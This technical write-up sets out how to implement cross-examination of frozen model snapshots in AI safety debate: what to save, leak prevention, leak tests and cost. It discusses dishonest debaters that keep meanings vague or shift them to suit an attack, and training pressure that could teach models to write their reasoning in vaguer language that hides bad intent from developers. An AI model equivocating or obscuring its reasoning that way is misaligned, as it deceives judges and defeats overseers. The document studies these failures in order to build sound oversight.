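Under the detailed rules of Barnes and colleagues, the examiner picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer for each question, and the program copies whoever wrote it as they were just after writing it. A question about entry 6 therefore goes to the statement snapshot, and a question about an objection goes to a copy of the objector.

A shorter summary in the same write-up is looser than the detailed rules. It gives the opponent after the first round as an example of an earlier version. That copy would have read the objections to its round 1 argument, so it could change the meaning of anything it wrote in that round. For text from round 1, a developer should follow the detailed rules.

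Tying the question to a text also protects honest debaters who use a word in two senses. One reader of the write-up asked about an honest argument in which *x* stands for 4 in one place and 2 in another because the debater squared it in between. Copies from the two places would truthfully give different values, which would look contradictory only if the examiner hid that the questions were about different passages. The reader thought that showing the context would probably resolve the problem.

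In their December 2020 rules, Barnes and Christiano save a copy at every statement, and the copy doesn't know which branch of the debate the debaters later followed. In the primes log, a copy from entry 2 doesn't know whether the next round will be about the numbers up to 10 or those above, so its answers have to hold up in both cases. Saving a copy so often takes few resources, since a snapshot is only text and settings until someone runs it.

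The copy's context must include the opponent's earlier claims, in order, because another debate rule has a debater judge each claim on the assumption that the opponent's earlier ones were right. Suppose an opponent claims that two entries in a company's accounts are both correct, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is, but not which. It should give the first entry a 50% probability of being correct and the second 0%, because if the first is correct, the second must be wrong. A copy without the first claim in its context would give the second entry 50% and seem to contradict the debater.

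Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) shows the rule in a diagram. Alice and Bob are copies of one model, and on his second move Bob questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. If the two take turns and Alice goes first, her copy lacks Bob's first reply and her own second statement. The answers go to the human judge. Hubinger also wants debaters to be able to question versions of their opponent from any earlier point and inspect their inner workings, but he doesn't say which point suits which question.

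Shorter definitions of cross-examination, such as those in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, roughly amount to wiping the opponent's memory and asking it something new. The result is closest to the start snapshot, but a developer still has to decide whether the wipe removes the instructions and the assigned answer. If it does, both debaters become the same model with no answer to defend, and the examiner is just asking that model for its opinion, which the judge could do directly. An honest debater with a correct but surprising answer would often lose that way, because the model's unprepared opinion would contradict it.

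### What to save besides the debate

The snapshot must reproduce what the model received when it wrote the statement, and speeches are only part of this.

The copy needs the debater's rules and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation). A debater limited to 250 characters will have left things out of its argument, and a copy that isn't given that limit can't explain why.

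The copy should also keep its assigned side, because its opponent's case depends on it. But in experiments where researchers assign the answers, an examiner can ask the copy which answer it was told to defend, and an admission would decide the debate without any argument. Researchers should forbid that question, or they will mostly be measuring how well copies hide their assignments. The problem disappears when debaters choose their own answers, as they would in real use, because a copy's admission that it believes something else is then the kind of evidence debate is supposed to find.

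**Source documents.** In the reading-comprehension experiments, a copy without the story could not say what a quotation referred to, and would probably invent something.

If the debater ran a program or looked up a web page, the snapshot should include the output the debater received. Fetching the page again could return a changed version. The snapshot should exclude results that arrived after the statement, even if the debater had already requested them.

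The opponent's simultaneous speech also stays out of the copy's context. In the primes log, entry 7 might list the primes up to 10 as 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the copy would then know that someone is counting carefully. It is easy to include the speech by mistake, because a program that keeps one shared transcript will save both speeches at the end of each round.

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, debaters can attach a number to a piece of text and cite it later, and the judge can trust that the number refers to the right text. Their iceberg question asks about "the iceberg's displacement" in claim (3). If the program numbers the claims only after both debaters have submitted them, a copy frozen before then has no claim (3). The program should replace the number in the question with the text it stands for.

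**Sampling settings.** Most services let a developer set a temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Suppose the answer depends on one token, and at a temperature of 1 the copy leaves out 5 in 70% of its answers, as in the earlier example. At temperature *T*, each probability becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At 0.5, the split is 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84% to 16%, so asking ten times would produce both answers about 81% of the time, down from 97%. At a temperature of 0 it never would, because the model always picks the most likely token. The copy should have the debater's temperature but a new random seed for each question, because with a fixed seed the ten answers could all be the same draw.

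The snapshot should record the exact model version, because a general product name may point to a newer model next month. In training, the weights change after each batch of debates, so the program has to ask its questions before the update or save the weights as well.

### Whether the copy keeps its hidden reasoning

Before writing entry 6, the dishonest debater may have reasoned privately about how to word its claim, and any such reasoning would have been in its context as it wrote. The hardest of these choices is whether to give the copy that reasoning.

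| What the reasoning contained | Copy with the reasoning | Copy without it |
|---|---|---|
| A definite meaning for "between" | Probably repeats it | Works it out again from the words, and may get the other meaning |
| A plan to keep the meaning open | May reveal the plan or carry it out | Has no plan, so different copies may choose different meanings |
| A plan to give one fixed meaning if asked | Gives that meaning | The same |
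| Nothing about the phrase | Chooses a meaning on the spot | The same |

An honest debater is usually better off if its copies keep its reasoning. Suppose that copies recover the intended meaning of a phrase 99% of the time with the reasoning and 80% of the time without it. If an examiner asks ten times, the chance of at least one answer that misses the intended meaning is about 10% with the reasoning and 89% without it. These rates are invented, but a phrase that needed questioning can be read in two ways, and a copy without the reasoning has to interpret it as any other reader would.

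The effect on a dishonest debater depends on its plan. If the debater plans to give one fixed meaning, this does not harm the examiner, because cross-examination is meant to force that commitment.

A plan to stay vague causes more trouble. Copies that share it can all give the same unhelpful answer, such as that the phrase has its ordinary meaning. Without the plan, some would probably commit to a meaning, and the examiner could show the judge that they disagree. But a copy that has the plan might describe it when asked. Nobody has measured which happens more often in a model trained to win debates. The worst kind of plan is conditional, with copies including 5 if the question mentions the count and leaving it out if the question mentions the addition. This works only if the question reveals which attack the examiner is making.

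The theory favours keeping the debater's reasoning in the copy's context, because the rewinding protocol and the proof by Barnes and colleagues both need a copy that still has the values its debater had fixed. A language model can hold such values in its weights, if they follow from facts it has learned, or in its context. But anything it decided while reasoning is only in its context.

Barnes defines a statement's meaning as what its author would have said if asked immediately afterwards, which leaves open whether the copy should receive the reasoning behind the statement. "Immediately" could mean just after the turn ends. Some systems delete a model's reasoning at that point, so a live debater questioned after entry 6 would have lost its reasoning, and a developer could fairly say that the copy should be in the same position. The word could also mean the instant the debater wrote the last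 word, when the reasoning was still there. This second reading is the better default because it gives more reliable answers about meaning. For reasoning from earlier turns, the copy should match the live debater. If the debater could still read its round 1 reasoning while writing in round 2, the copy should have it too.

Keeping the debater's reasoning in the copy's context has a drawback in training. If a copy sometimes reveals a dishonest plan and loses the debate, training will favour debaters that don't write such plans down. They might become more honest, but they might also learn to reason in vaguer language, which would make it harder for developers to find bad intentions by reading the reasoning. Keeping the reasoning could also hurt honest debaters. A careful one may spend half its reasoning on doubts that it later resolves, and an examiner could coax the copy into repeating those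 doubts.

The examiner sees only the copy's answer, so it cannot tell whether a supposed quotation from the reasoning is real. The program has the text of the reasoning, so it could search for the quoted words and mark the quotation as genuine or not, without showing the examiner anything else.

Hubinger proposes going further by letting each debater examine the other with transparency tools, which use a network's internal values to work out what it is computing. A snapshot of an open model is enough for this, because the same weights and context will reproduce essentially the same values. But he warns that the second debater must defend an answer it considers less likely, and so must make arguments it doesn't believe. Anyone who treats every such argument as deception would fault a debater for following the rules, whether they inspect its internal values or get a copy to repeat its private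 reasoning.

Whether the snapshot can include the reasoning depends on where the model runs. Developers who run an open model on their own computers can see and save every token. A commercial service may return the full reasoning, a summary, an encrypted block that only the service can read, or nothing. An encrypted block is enough if the service accepts it back and passes it to the model. A summary is not enough, because the copy would receive a description of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Developers need to check the documentation for the exact version they use, including whether the service drops reasoning from earlier turns without an error message.

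Most services report how many tokens they processed, which can confirm what the copy received. If the context was 6,000 tokens, the reasoning 2,000, the statement 100 and the question 60, the service should report about 8,160. A count near 6,160 means the reasoning is missing.

The other test is to ask a model to choose a four-digit number in its private reasoning without writing it in its reply. The program then saves a snapshot and asks ten copies for the number. The copies should agree if they receive the reasoning. The test needs repeating in several separate conversations, because models choose some numbers more often than others. If the copies give the same number in every conversation, they are probably giving one the model often chooses, rather than reading it from the reasoning.

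A separate setting controls how much new private reasoning the copy can do before it answers. More reasoning helps an honest copy with a technical question, but it also gives a dishonest copy time to work out where the debate is probably heading. A copy with no private reasoning has to think within its 200-character answer. The fairest choice is to allow both sides the same small, fixed amount.

### Telling the copy that it is being questioned

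The rules of Barnes and colleagues do not cover what to tell the copy. The copy receives the question as the next message after its own statement. Without an explanation, it may treat the message as the opponent's next speech and reply with an argument, or wait for a moderator.

A copy that believes it is the live debater expects to defend its answer in the next round, while one that knows it is a copy may conclude that nobody will ask it anything again. How much this belief changes the copy's answers will depend on training. If copies earn a reward when their debater wins, they will learn to protect the debater whether or not they know they are copies. If they earn nothing, their answers will change only as the weights they share with the debater change.

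Hiding the questioning is unlikely to work for long, because a short question about one phrase looks nothing like a speech and a model will learn to recognise it over thousands of debates. Explaining the procedure in the opening rules is better. Both debaters then know from entry 1 that their opponent may question a saved copy about anything they write, so they have a reason to decide what a phrase means before they use it. The notes in the human team game served the same purpose. A dishonest debater can use the warning to prepare, but the preparation is harmless if it produces one fixed answer.

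The question should come with a short standard notice, for example that the opponent has a question about the last statement and that the answer can be up to 200 characters long. The wording should be the same whether the examiner asks one minute or six rounds later. A notice that the debate "has now finished" or that a claim "is under dispute" would give the copy information the live debater did not have when it wrote the statement.

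### The procedure

```
when a debater finishes a statement:
    record the exact model version and sampling settings
    record the context exactly as the model received it
    record the private reasoning, then the statement
    store all of this as a read-only snapshot
    only now add the opponent's speech to the debater's log

when the examiner asks question Q about a statement:
    load the snapshot stored with that statement
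    replace any reference numbers in Q with the text they stand for
    input = snapshot + standard notice + Q
    answer = new run of the recorded model version,
             same settings, new random seed
    store input + answer as a new snapshot, linked to the old one
    return the answer to the examiner
```

The order of the last two steps in the first half matters most, because if the program adds the opponent's speech before saving, the copy receives entry 7. Storing the answer as a new snapshot lets the examiner ask follow-up questions without changing the original snapshot, so the next fresh question still starts from entry 6.

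The program should run the same procedure for the honest debater, whose log differs because the debater read the answer to its question before writing its objection. When it says that only one prime lies between 5 and 10, it is using "between" in the sense its opponent's copy gave. If its log omits the exchange, a copy of the honest debater won't know that the two sides had agreed on a definition, and it might give the other reading if the dishonest debater asks what "between" means. An examiner's log should therefore include the questions and answers it has read, in the order in which it read them.

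## Keeping later debate content away from the copy

A snapshot taken just after entry 6 of the primes debate holds no later content. But later content can still reach the copy through the examiner, who has often read further before writing a question, or through files, stored conversations or other copies that the program may connect it to. The proofs assume that this never happens. The remedies in this section are mostly based on how the software works and still need testing on real debates.

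### How a question gives away the attack

Suppose the honest debater plans to dispute the claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". It could word its question to a copy from entry 6 in several ways.

| Question | What the copy can work out | Safe answer for a dishonest copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Which numbers does 'between 5 and 10' cover? Use <, > and =." | The opponent wants a definition | It has to guess |
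| "I can only find one prime there. Which numbers does 'between 5 and 10' cover?" | The opponent disputes the count | From 5 up to 10, so that 5 and 7 both count |
| "Your two ranges mustn't overlap. Which numbers does 'between 5 and 10' cover?" | The opponent disputes the addition | Above 5 and up to 10 |

With the second wording, the honest debater loses its objection, because the copy can choose the range that makes the count true. The honest debater could still attack the addition, but only if it hasn't yet submitted its objection. In the primes debate, it asks before objecting, so a careless question does less damage. But the rules of Barnes and colleagues also allow questions about a statement from several rounds ago, when the examiner can no longer change its line of attack. It is therefore safer to ask about an ambiguous phrase as soon as it appears.

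A yes-or-no question such as "Does the range leave out 5?" can also push the copy towards one answer, even if it doesn't mention the debate. The iceberg question avoids this by naming both readings.

One added sentence can change a model's answer a lot. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models each debate a copy of itself on policy questions and bet privately on its own chance of winning. When the instructions said only that the opponent was equally capable, the average opening bet was 64.1%. When they also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average fell to 50.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini bet 50% every time, though Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36%. A dishonest copy could adjust its answer just as readily if it saw a hint about which answer was safe.

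The most reliable way to keep information out of a text is not to give it to the writer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters' instructions leave out the opponent's name and the letters A and B, so the speeches never mention them and the program can swap the two sides' speeches without running the debate again. In the interactive version, the researchers had to put these labels back because people refer to debaters by name or letter. An examiner's free-text question can similarly reveal information that was withheld from the copy.

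### Templates, rewriting and decoys

With fixed templates, the examiner marks a phrase in the opponent's statement, and the program inserts it into a standard question such as "Which numbers does [phrase] cover?" With 10 templates and 50 phrases, there are 500 possible questions, so the choice carries at most about 9 bits of information. A freely written question of 200 characters carries about 200 bits, by the common rough estimate of one bit per character of English.

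However, a single bit is enough to reveal whether the examiner will attack the count or the addition. If examiners tended to use one template before disputing a count and another before disputing an addition, a model trained on thousands of debates against itself could learn the pattern. The program should therefore choose at random between equivalent templates. Templates also don't work when the copy rejects every reading offered, as in the third case of the iceberg debate.

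The program can have a third model rewrite the examiner's question before the copy receives it. This model gets the debate up to the snapshot and the examiner's draft, with instructions to remove anything that isn't in the snapshot or that favours an answer. For example, it would cut "I can only find one prime there" and leave the question about the range. The only later content it receives is what's in the draft, so it can't add more. But it may miss a subtle hint or change the meaning of the question, so the examiner should be able to reject a rewrite. The program should also store the final wording, since that is the question the copy answered.

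A developer can measure how much the rewritten questions still give away by having another model read the snapshot and the question, then guess which claim the examiner will dispute. If the questions give nothing away and examiners attack the count and the addition equally often, about half the guesses should be right. In 100 debates, luck alone would produce 60 or more correct guesses less than 3% of the time. If one attack is more common, the developer should compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when it sees only the snapshot.

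A frozen copy of the examiner, taken at the same moment as the debater's snapshot, could also write the question. The live examiner would only mark the phrase. Because the examiner's copy hasn't read the later debate, its wording can't reveal any of it. But the copy may not see why the phrase matters, which sometimes becomes clear only once the debate has narrowed.

**Decoy questions.** Even from a neutral question, the copy can infer which statement interests the opponent. This matters little in the "between" example, because the copy still has to guess which attack is coming. It matters more if copies hedge whenever they suspect a claim is under attack. The program can hide this interest by also asking about statements nobody disputes. Each copy sees only one question, so decoys work only if debaters have learned in training that most questions are harmless. With three decoys for every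 real question, one question in four is about a dispute, but the program has to run four times as many copies.

The two can be mixed, as in the conference-schedule protocol of Zhang and colleagues. In each round, the person checks a randomly chosen requirement with a probability fixed in advance, and otherwise asks whatever the conversation suggests. The random checks preserve the guarantee even though the model's answers influence the other questions. A debate program could likewise draw a fixed share of its questions at random. But random checks rarely find a single error. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who checks correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to accept a schedule with 100 requirements. The examiner should therefore choose most questions itself. The answers to decoys are still useful because they show how often a debater's copies disagree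 when nothing is at stake.

A program could also bluff by questioning one copy as if the count were in dispute and another as if the addition were. If the debater changes its meaning to suit the attack, the copies' answers would contradict each other. But an honest debater that is easily swayed might also contradict itself, and bluffing conflicts with the judge's instructions, which assume that one side never misleads, so bluffs are better kept for testing.

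For a first question about what a phrase means, a template is enough and adds almost no overhead. Follow-up questions need free text, so they require a rewriter. Decoys are worth adding only if tests show that copies answer differently when they suspect an attack.

### Leaks through the software

A copy that sees earlier questions and answers can adjust its next answer to match them. Suppose the examiner asks one copy what "between 5 and 10" means and another which primes the debater counted there. If the first says the range starts above 5 and the second lists 5 and 7, the examiner has found a contradiction. If the program puts both questions in one context, the copy can make its list fit its definition. To check that each question starts from the original snapshot, the program can store a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes if any character does, and compare it with a hash of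 the context before adding the question.

**Stored conversations.** Some services store the conversation on their own servers, so the program sends only the new message and an identifier. If it sends the live debater's identifier, the "copy" reads the whole debate, and the live debater may later read the question put to the copy. The program can avoid this by sending the copy's full context with each request. If only the service holds the hidden reasoning, the program has to branch from the turn that contains the statement, where the service allows it.

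A chat product may save facts from one conversation and add them to the next, such as the fact that the user is arguing about whether a range includes 5. Developers should turn memory off for both debaters and copies. They can then check for leaks by reversing the test for hidden reasoning. They put a random four-digit number into the debate after entry 6 and ask copies from entry 6 for it. A copy would guess the number about once in 10,000 tries, so a single correct answer almost certainly means a leak.

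In a long debate, a program may replace early speeches with a summary to save space. A summary written in round 4 might include a remark that the endpoints of the range in entry 6 are in dispute, and a snapshot rebuilt from that summary would contain the remark too. The program should store the original text when the debater writes its statement. A snapshot should include a summary only if the debater was working from it when it wrote the statement.

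**Files and tools.** A copy from entry 6 could find the plan for round 3 in a notes file that the live debater has since updated, or in values left in a running program. The program that runs the debate can save the files with the context, give each copy a fresh set and delete that set afterwards, so copies can't leave notes for each other. Giving the copy no tools is simpler, and it seldom needs them to explain a phrase.

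If a developer asks for ten answers in a single response, the model writes each answer after reading the ones before it, so the answers aren't independent. Ten separate runs avoid this. The same problem arises if the examiner writes "another copy of you said the range starts above 5". That is a legitimate follow-up, but the reply isn't independent evidence. Prefix caching doesn't cause this problem, because it only reuses computation for text that the copy receives anyway.

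A model trained repeatedly on the same debate may learn where its opponents usually attack, and a frozen copy would have learned this too because it has the same weights. Developers can reduce this problem by using new questions, especially when they test the method.

### Debate programs that already hide speeches

Several debate programs already hide text from one debater that the other can read. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, both debaters write at the same time and see only earlier rounds, because earlier work found that taking turns can bias the judge towards whoever speaks second. Prasad and Nguyen withhold the opponent's current speech so that neither side gains by going first. Both teams have published their code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also keep each debater from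 seeing the opponent's current speech.

These programs let a debater read its opponent's speech as soon as the round is over, but a frozen copy must never read it. A copy whose context runs a round or two too long may also defend a claim more confidently than its debater did when writing it. In debates between different models, Prasad and Nguyen found that the debaters' average bet on winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last, even though each side had by then read the other's objections.

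Choosing a snapshot by round number isn't precise enough for every design. In Elasky and colleagues' design, both debaters can read the critic's reasons before either gives a speech, so a snapshot of the proposer after its first speech would include the critic's objection. To ask what the proposer meant in its solution, the program needs a snapshot from just after the proposer wrote it.

### When the live debater may read its copy's answers

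Under the detailed rules of Barnes and colleagues, the exchange replaces the examiner's argument for that round, so the opponent reads the exchange only after submitting its own argument. The rules don't cover what the opponent may read when the questioning is private, as in the primes debate.

If the live debater reads each question immediately, it learns what interests the examiner before the examiner attacks. But an honest debater that never reads the questions may later use a word such as "between" in a sense that its copy has already ruled out.

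A reasonable compromise is to add the exchange to the opponent's log once the examiner has submitted an objection that depends on it. In the primes log, that is just after entry 8. When the dishonest debater decides whether to concede the objection, it then knows which definition its copy gave but can no longer change it. Questions that the examiner never uses can stay hidden until the debate is over, because they would mostly reveal attacks the examiner considered and dropped.

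The opponent also needs a way to answer an unrepresentative quotation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition allows a debater to question its own copies, so the opponent could ask its copies the same question and show what they usually say. It should have to use the question's stored wording, since it could otherwise reword the question to get a more favorable answer.

### A three-condition test for leaks

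The following proposed test builds on the method of Huang and Zhang, who replayed a conversation with and without one line of pushback.

The developer prepares three versions of the primes debate that are identical up to entry 6. The first stops there. The second continues with the real later content, in which the opponent disputes the count. The third continues with invented content of the same length, in which the opponent disputes the addition. The developer asks copies from all three versions the same neutral question and records how many say that the range leaves out 5.

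The test needs two stages. First, the developer pastes the later content directly into the copy's context to see whether this debater changes its answer to suit the attack. If it doesn't, the second stage can't reveal a leak. In the second stage, the later content stays in the live debate and the program builds the copy as usual. If nothing leaks, all three versions should give about the same result. The percentages in this example are invented.

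| Debate after entry 6 | Later content pasted in | Program without a leak | Program with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| True: count disputed | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Invented: addition disputed | 90% | 70% | 82% |

The invented content shows whether the answers change in response to the attack or only because the context is longer. In the last column, the answers move in opposite directions, each towards the answer that is safe against the corresponding attack.

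Small samples can easily mislead. If 7 of 10 copies leave out 5 in one condition and 4 of 10 do in another, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. With 28 of 40 against 16 of 40, that falls to about 1%. To plan a test, a developer can use the standard approximation for comparing two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

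Here *n* is the number of answers needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Shares to tell apart | Answers needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 40 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 70% and 60% | 354 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,374 |

In the example with a leak, comparing true content with no content (55% against 70%) would take 160 answers per condition. Comparing true with invented content (55% against 82%) would take only 43, because the two attacks shift the answers in opposite directions.

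A test that finds no difference only limits how large a leak could be. With 354 answers per condition and a rate of 70% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points either way. Hundreds of answers about "between" also don't test for leaks on other phrases. A developer could instead take 20 answers per condition in each of 50 debates and count the debates in which the true content moved the answers towards the safe answer. If there were no leak, 33 or more of the 50 would move that way less than 2% of the time.

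The neutral question tests only the software. To test the examiner's wording, the developer repeats the second stage but has an examiner who has read each version write the question. If the answers were steady with the neutral question but now change with the attack, the examiner's wording is revealing the attack to the copy.

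## What the questions cost, and limits on their number and length

Testing for leaks can take hundreds of copies, and an examiner following the rules of Barnes and colleagues may run about ten for a single question. Knowing which part of the questioning is expensive helps a developer decide what to limit.

### The cost of one question

Commercial services charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. Hidden reasoning counts as output. If an examiner puts one question to *n* copies, the added cost is:

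*n* × [*i*(*S* + *Q*) + *o*(*H* + *A*)] + *i*(*E* + *nA*) + *o*(*G* + *Q*)

- *i* and *o* are the prices of an input token and an output token.
- *S* is the length of the snapshot, including any hidden reasoning it keeps.
- *Q* and *A* are the lengths of the question and the answer.
- *H* is the hidden reasoning a copy does before it answers.
- *E* is the examiner's own context, and *G* is the hidden reasoning it does before it writes the question.

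The first half covers the copies, and the second covers the examiner, which reads its own context to write the question and later reads the *n* answers. The judge's reading adds almost nothing, because a question and answer of 200 characters each total about 100 tokens. Using three decoys for every real question would multiply the first half by four. Using a model to rewrite questions would add one more run that reads the snapshot.

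In most debates *S* is much larger than *Q* and *A*, so without hidden reasoning nearly all the cost comes from rereading the same snapshot.

### Reading the snapshot once

A model computes intermediate values for each token it reads and uses them when it writes. With prefix caching, the service stores these values and loads them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. Copies made from one snapshot share all the tokens up to that point, so prefix caching suits them well.

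Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and the equivalent guide from OpenAI gave these rates in autumn 2026, as multiples of the ordinary input price:

| Service and minimum lifetime of the stored values | First reading | Each later reading | Ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Anthropic, 5 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic, 1 hour | 2 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, 30 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 | 2.15 |
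| OpenAI, 12 hours | 2.5 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

With the shorter lifetimes, caching saves money from the second question onward. Later readings are even cheaper on two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each costs 0.05 times the price of an uncached reading, which lowers the total for ten readings to 1.7 times that price.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At these prices, reading the 20,000-token snapshot from the start of this report ten times costs $0.80 without caching and about $0.14 with it. If each copy also reasons for 1,000 tokens, the reasoning adds $0.20 either way. Hidden reasoning costs more than reading the snapshot once it exceeds 4,000 tokens per answer without caching, or 680 with it. Caching matters even more for a leak test, where reading the snapshot for 354 answers would cost about $28 without caching and about $1.50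 with it.

The first copy may not have to pay for the whole snapshot. If the debater's own run used caching, the service has already stored the context that the debater read, and the first copy adds only the statement and the reasoning behind it. But the copy's request must match the debater's from the first token. Several sensible choices break the match:

- **A different reasoning allowance.** On Anthropic's service, changing how much a model may reason generally discards the stored conversation. Some newer models from both companies accept the change as a message at the end instead, which keeps the earlier part usable.
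- **No tools for the copy.** Deleting the tool definitions changes the start of the request. OpenAI advises leaving them in place and switching off tool use with a setting. On Anthropic's service that setting also discards the stored conversation, so the program should leave it alone and refuse to run any tool that the copy calls.
- **Dropped reasoning.** Some older Claude models remove earlier hidden reasoning when a new user message arrives. This breaks the match and also takes away context the copy may need.

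The stored values become available only when the first response begins, so a program that sends all ten requests at once could be charged the higher first-reading price ten times, which costs more than not caching. It should send one request, wait for the answer to start, then send the other nine. Anthropic counts the five minutes from the start of a request, and each reuse restarts the count at no charge. A question about a statement from several rounds ago may still arrive after the stored values have expired, and the program is then charged for a full first reading.

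Short debates may not qualify for caching. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists minimums between 512 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. The primes debate up to entry 6 probably takes a few hundred. OpenAI points out that lengthening a short text until it qualifies can be cheaper. For ten requests, this saves money if the original has at least 221 tokens. A 400-token snapshot read ten times costs as much as 4,000 ordinary tokens, while one lengthened to 1,024 tokens costs as much as about 2,200. The extra text could be worked examples in the opening rules. It would have to be in the debater's context too, because otherwise the copy would read something its debater never saw.

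### Ten questions in a training run

The researchers who trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic in July 2026 also estimated the training cost. In the longer version of their game, a debate takes about 10,000 input tokens at $0.12 per million and 4,500 output tokens at $0.30 per million. They ran 512 debates before each update of the weights, so these tokens cost about $1.30 per update. The training pass, which calculates how to change the weights, adds the cost of about 8,000 tokens per debate at $0.36 per million. The researchers put the total at around $2.50 per update, or $250 for a run of 100 updates.

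Suppose that in every debate the critic asks ten copies of the proposer, frozen just after it wrote its solution, one 50-token question. Instructions take about 200 tokens, and the proposer's reasoning and solution take up to 768 each, so each copy's context is about 1,750 tokens long. The critic's context is about as long, and each answer takes 50 tokens. The second column of the table assumes Anthropic's and OpenAI's usual cache rates, which a training service may not offer.

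| Added cost per training step | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Copies read the snapshot | $1.08 | $0.23 |
| Copies read the question and write the answers | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Examiner's reading and writing | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| **Total without hidden reasoning** | **$1.33** | **$0.48** |
| Copies reason for 1,000 tokens each | $1.54 | $1.54 |
| **Total with hidden reasoning** | **$2.86** | **$2.02** |

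(Rounding accounts for the small gaps in the totals.)

Without caching or hidden reasoning, questioning raises the cost of each step by about half, and the snapshot makes up about 80% of the increase. With caching, questioning raises the cost of each step by only about a fifth. If the copies reason for 1,000 tokens each, their reasoning is the largest part of the added cost with or without caching, and with caching it makes up three quarters. To reduce the cost of questioning, a developer should therefore turn on caching first, then limit the copies' reasoning. Shortening the answers saves very little.

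### Training on the copies' answers

These figures assume that the copies' answers don't go through the training pass. If they do, each answer's whole context goes through too, and ten answers add 18,500 tokens per debate. At $0.36 per million tokens, that costs about $3.40 a step, more than the original debate. Prefix caching normally doesn't help, because training has to backpropagate through the context as well. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the cost rises to about $5.25 a step.

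Training on the answers is worth the extra resources because the rule is meant to shape behaviour. A debater that loses because its copies disagreed should learn to settle on a meaning, and it learns this most directly if training adjusts the answers themselves. Training only on the speeches would still teach it something, since they are also penalised for the loss, but the effect would be weaker.

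A cheaper compromise is to train on one of the ten answers, which costs about $0.34 a step without hidden reasoning. The program must pick that answer at random. If it always used the one the examiner showed the judge, the training data would be mostly bad answers, even for a debater that answers well nine times out of ten.

Developers also have to choose what to compare each answer with. In the July 2026 study, the software ran eight debates on each problem, averaged the rewards separately for each role, and trained on how far each debate's reward was above or below the average. Ten answers from one debate all share its result, so if they were compared only with each other, the differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

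### Waiting for the answers

Ten copies can work at the same time, so they take little longer than one. The delay comes from steps that must run in sequence. A debate in the July 2026 study had six such steps, counting private reasoning. An examination adds two, the question and the answer, and each follow-up question adds two more. These steps are quick when the texts are short, but a copy that reasons for 1,000 tokens writes more than any debater in that study could write in one step.

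Caching can also reduce the time before a model starts to answer, by up to 80% according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, though the saving is probably small for a snapshot of 1,750 tokens. On models older than GPT-5.6, requests that begin with the same text tend to go to the same machine, but above about 15 requests a minute, some go to a machine without the stored values. Since all 512 debates would open with the same rules, the program should use a separate cache key for each debate.

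### What the limits on length prevent

Each limit in the 2020 rules of Barnes and colleagues prevents one kind of abuse, but it can also do harm.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 characters per question | Arguing with the copy, or telling it about the later debate | A question that must offer several readings |
| 200 characters per answer | A speech in place of an answer | An exact definition, or an honest account of why no reading fits |
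| About ten tries | An endless search for a slip | Finding a contradiction that appears only rarely |

The examples in Barnes and colleagues fit easily within 200 characters. The question about "between 5 and 10" takes about 60 characters and the answer about 35. The iceberg question takes about 130 and offers two readings, but the same write-up contains several others, one of which depends on the word "weight", which itself has two senses. A 200-character question could not set out all of these, so the examiner would have to ask an open question and rely on a precise answer.

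For this reason, answers should probably have more room than questions. A longer question can reveal more of the examiner's attack to the copy, a risk that longer answers don't carry. A 400-character limit on answers would add about $0.11 per step to the cost of the training example, because the copies would write more text and the examiner would then read it. The copies might use the extra space to argue, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did until it had a word limit.

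The character limits don't restrict hidden reasoning, so that needs its own cap in tokens. The program also needs a rule for answers that are too long. Cutting an answer off at the 200th character could remove an exception or a "not". Drawing a new answer would favour copies that answer briefly over copies that answer carefully. It is fairer to let the same copy shorten its answer once, then count the answer as a refusal if it is still too long. If a question cites earlier text by number, the limit should apply before the program inserts that text, since the examiner can't control the length of its opponent's sentences.

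### Longer speeches since 2020

Limits on speeches have become looser since then, but few of the studies that set them allowed questions.

| Debate | Limit on speeches | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues, early free-form debates | 350 characters per statement | No separate limit |
| Barnes and colleagues, 2020 rules | 250 characters for an argument, 250 for objections | 200 characters each way, about ten tries |
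| Proposer and critic training, July 2026 | 768 tokens per output | None |
| Kenton and colleagues | 150 words for the critic | None |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 words per turn, three turns each | Only in consultancy |
| American policy debate | 8 or 9 minutes, then 5 or 6 for rebuttals | Four sessions of 3 minutes |

Carro and colleagues set a 100-word limit to hold the attention of human judges. Barnes and colleagues also limited length, because their judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. A model judge doesn't get bored, so its developer can allow longer exchanges. Limits still matter for a weak judge, because long text may sway or confuse it.

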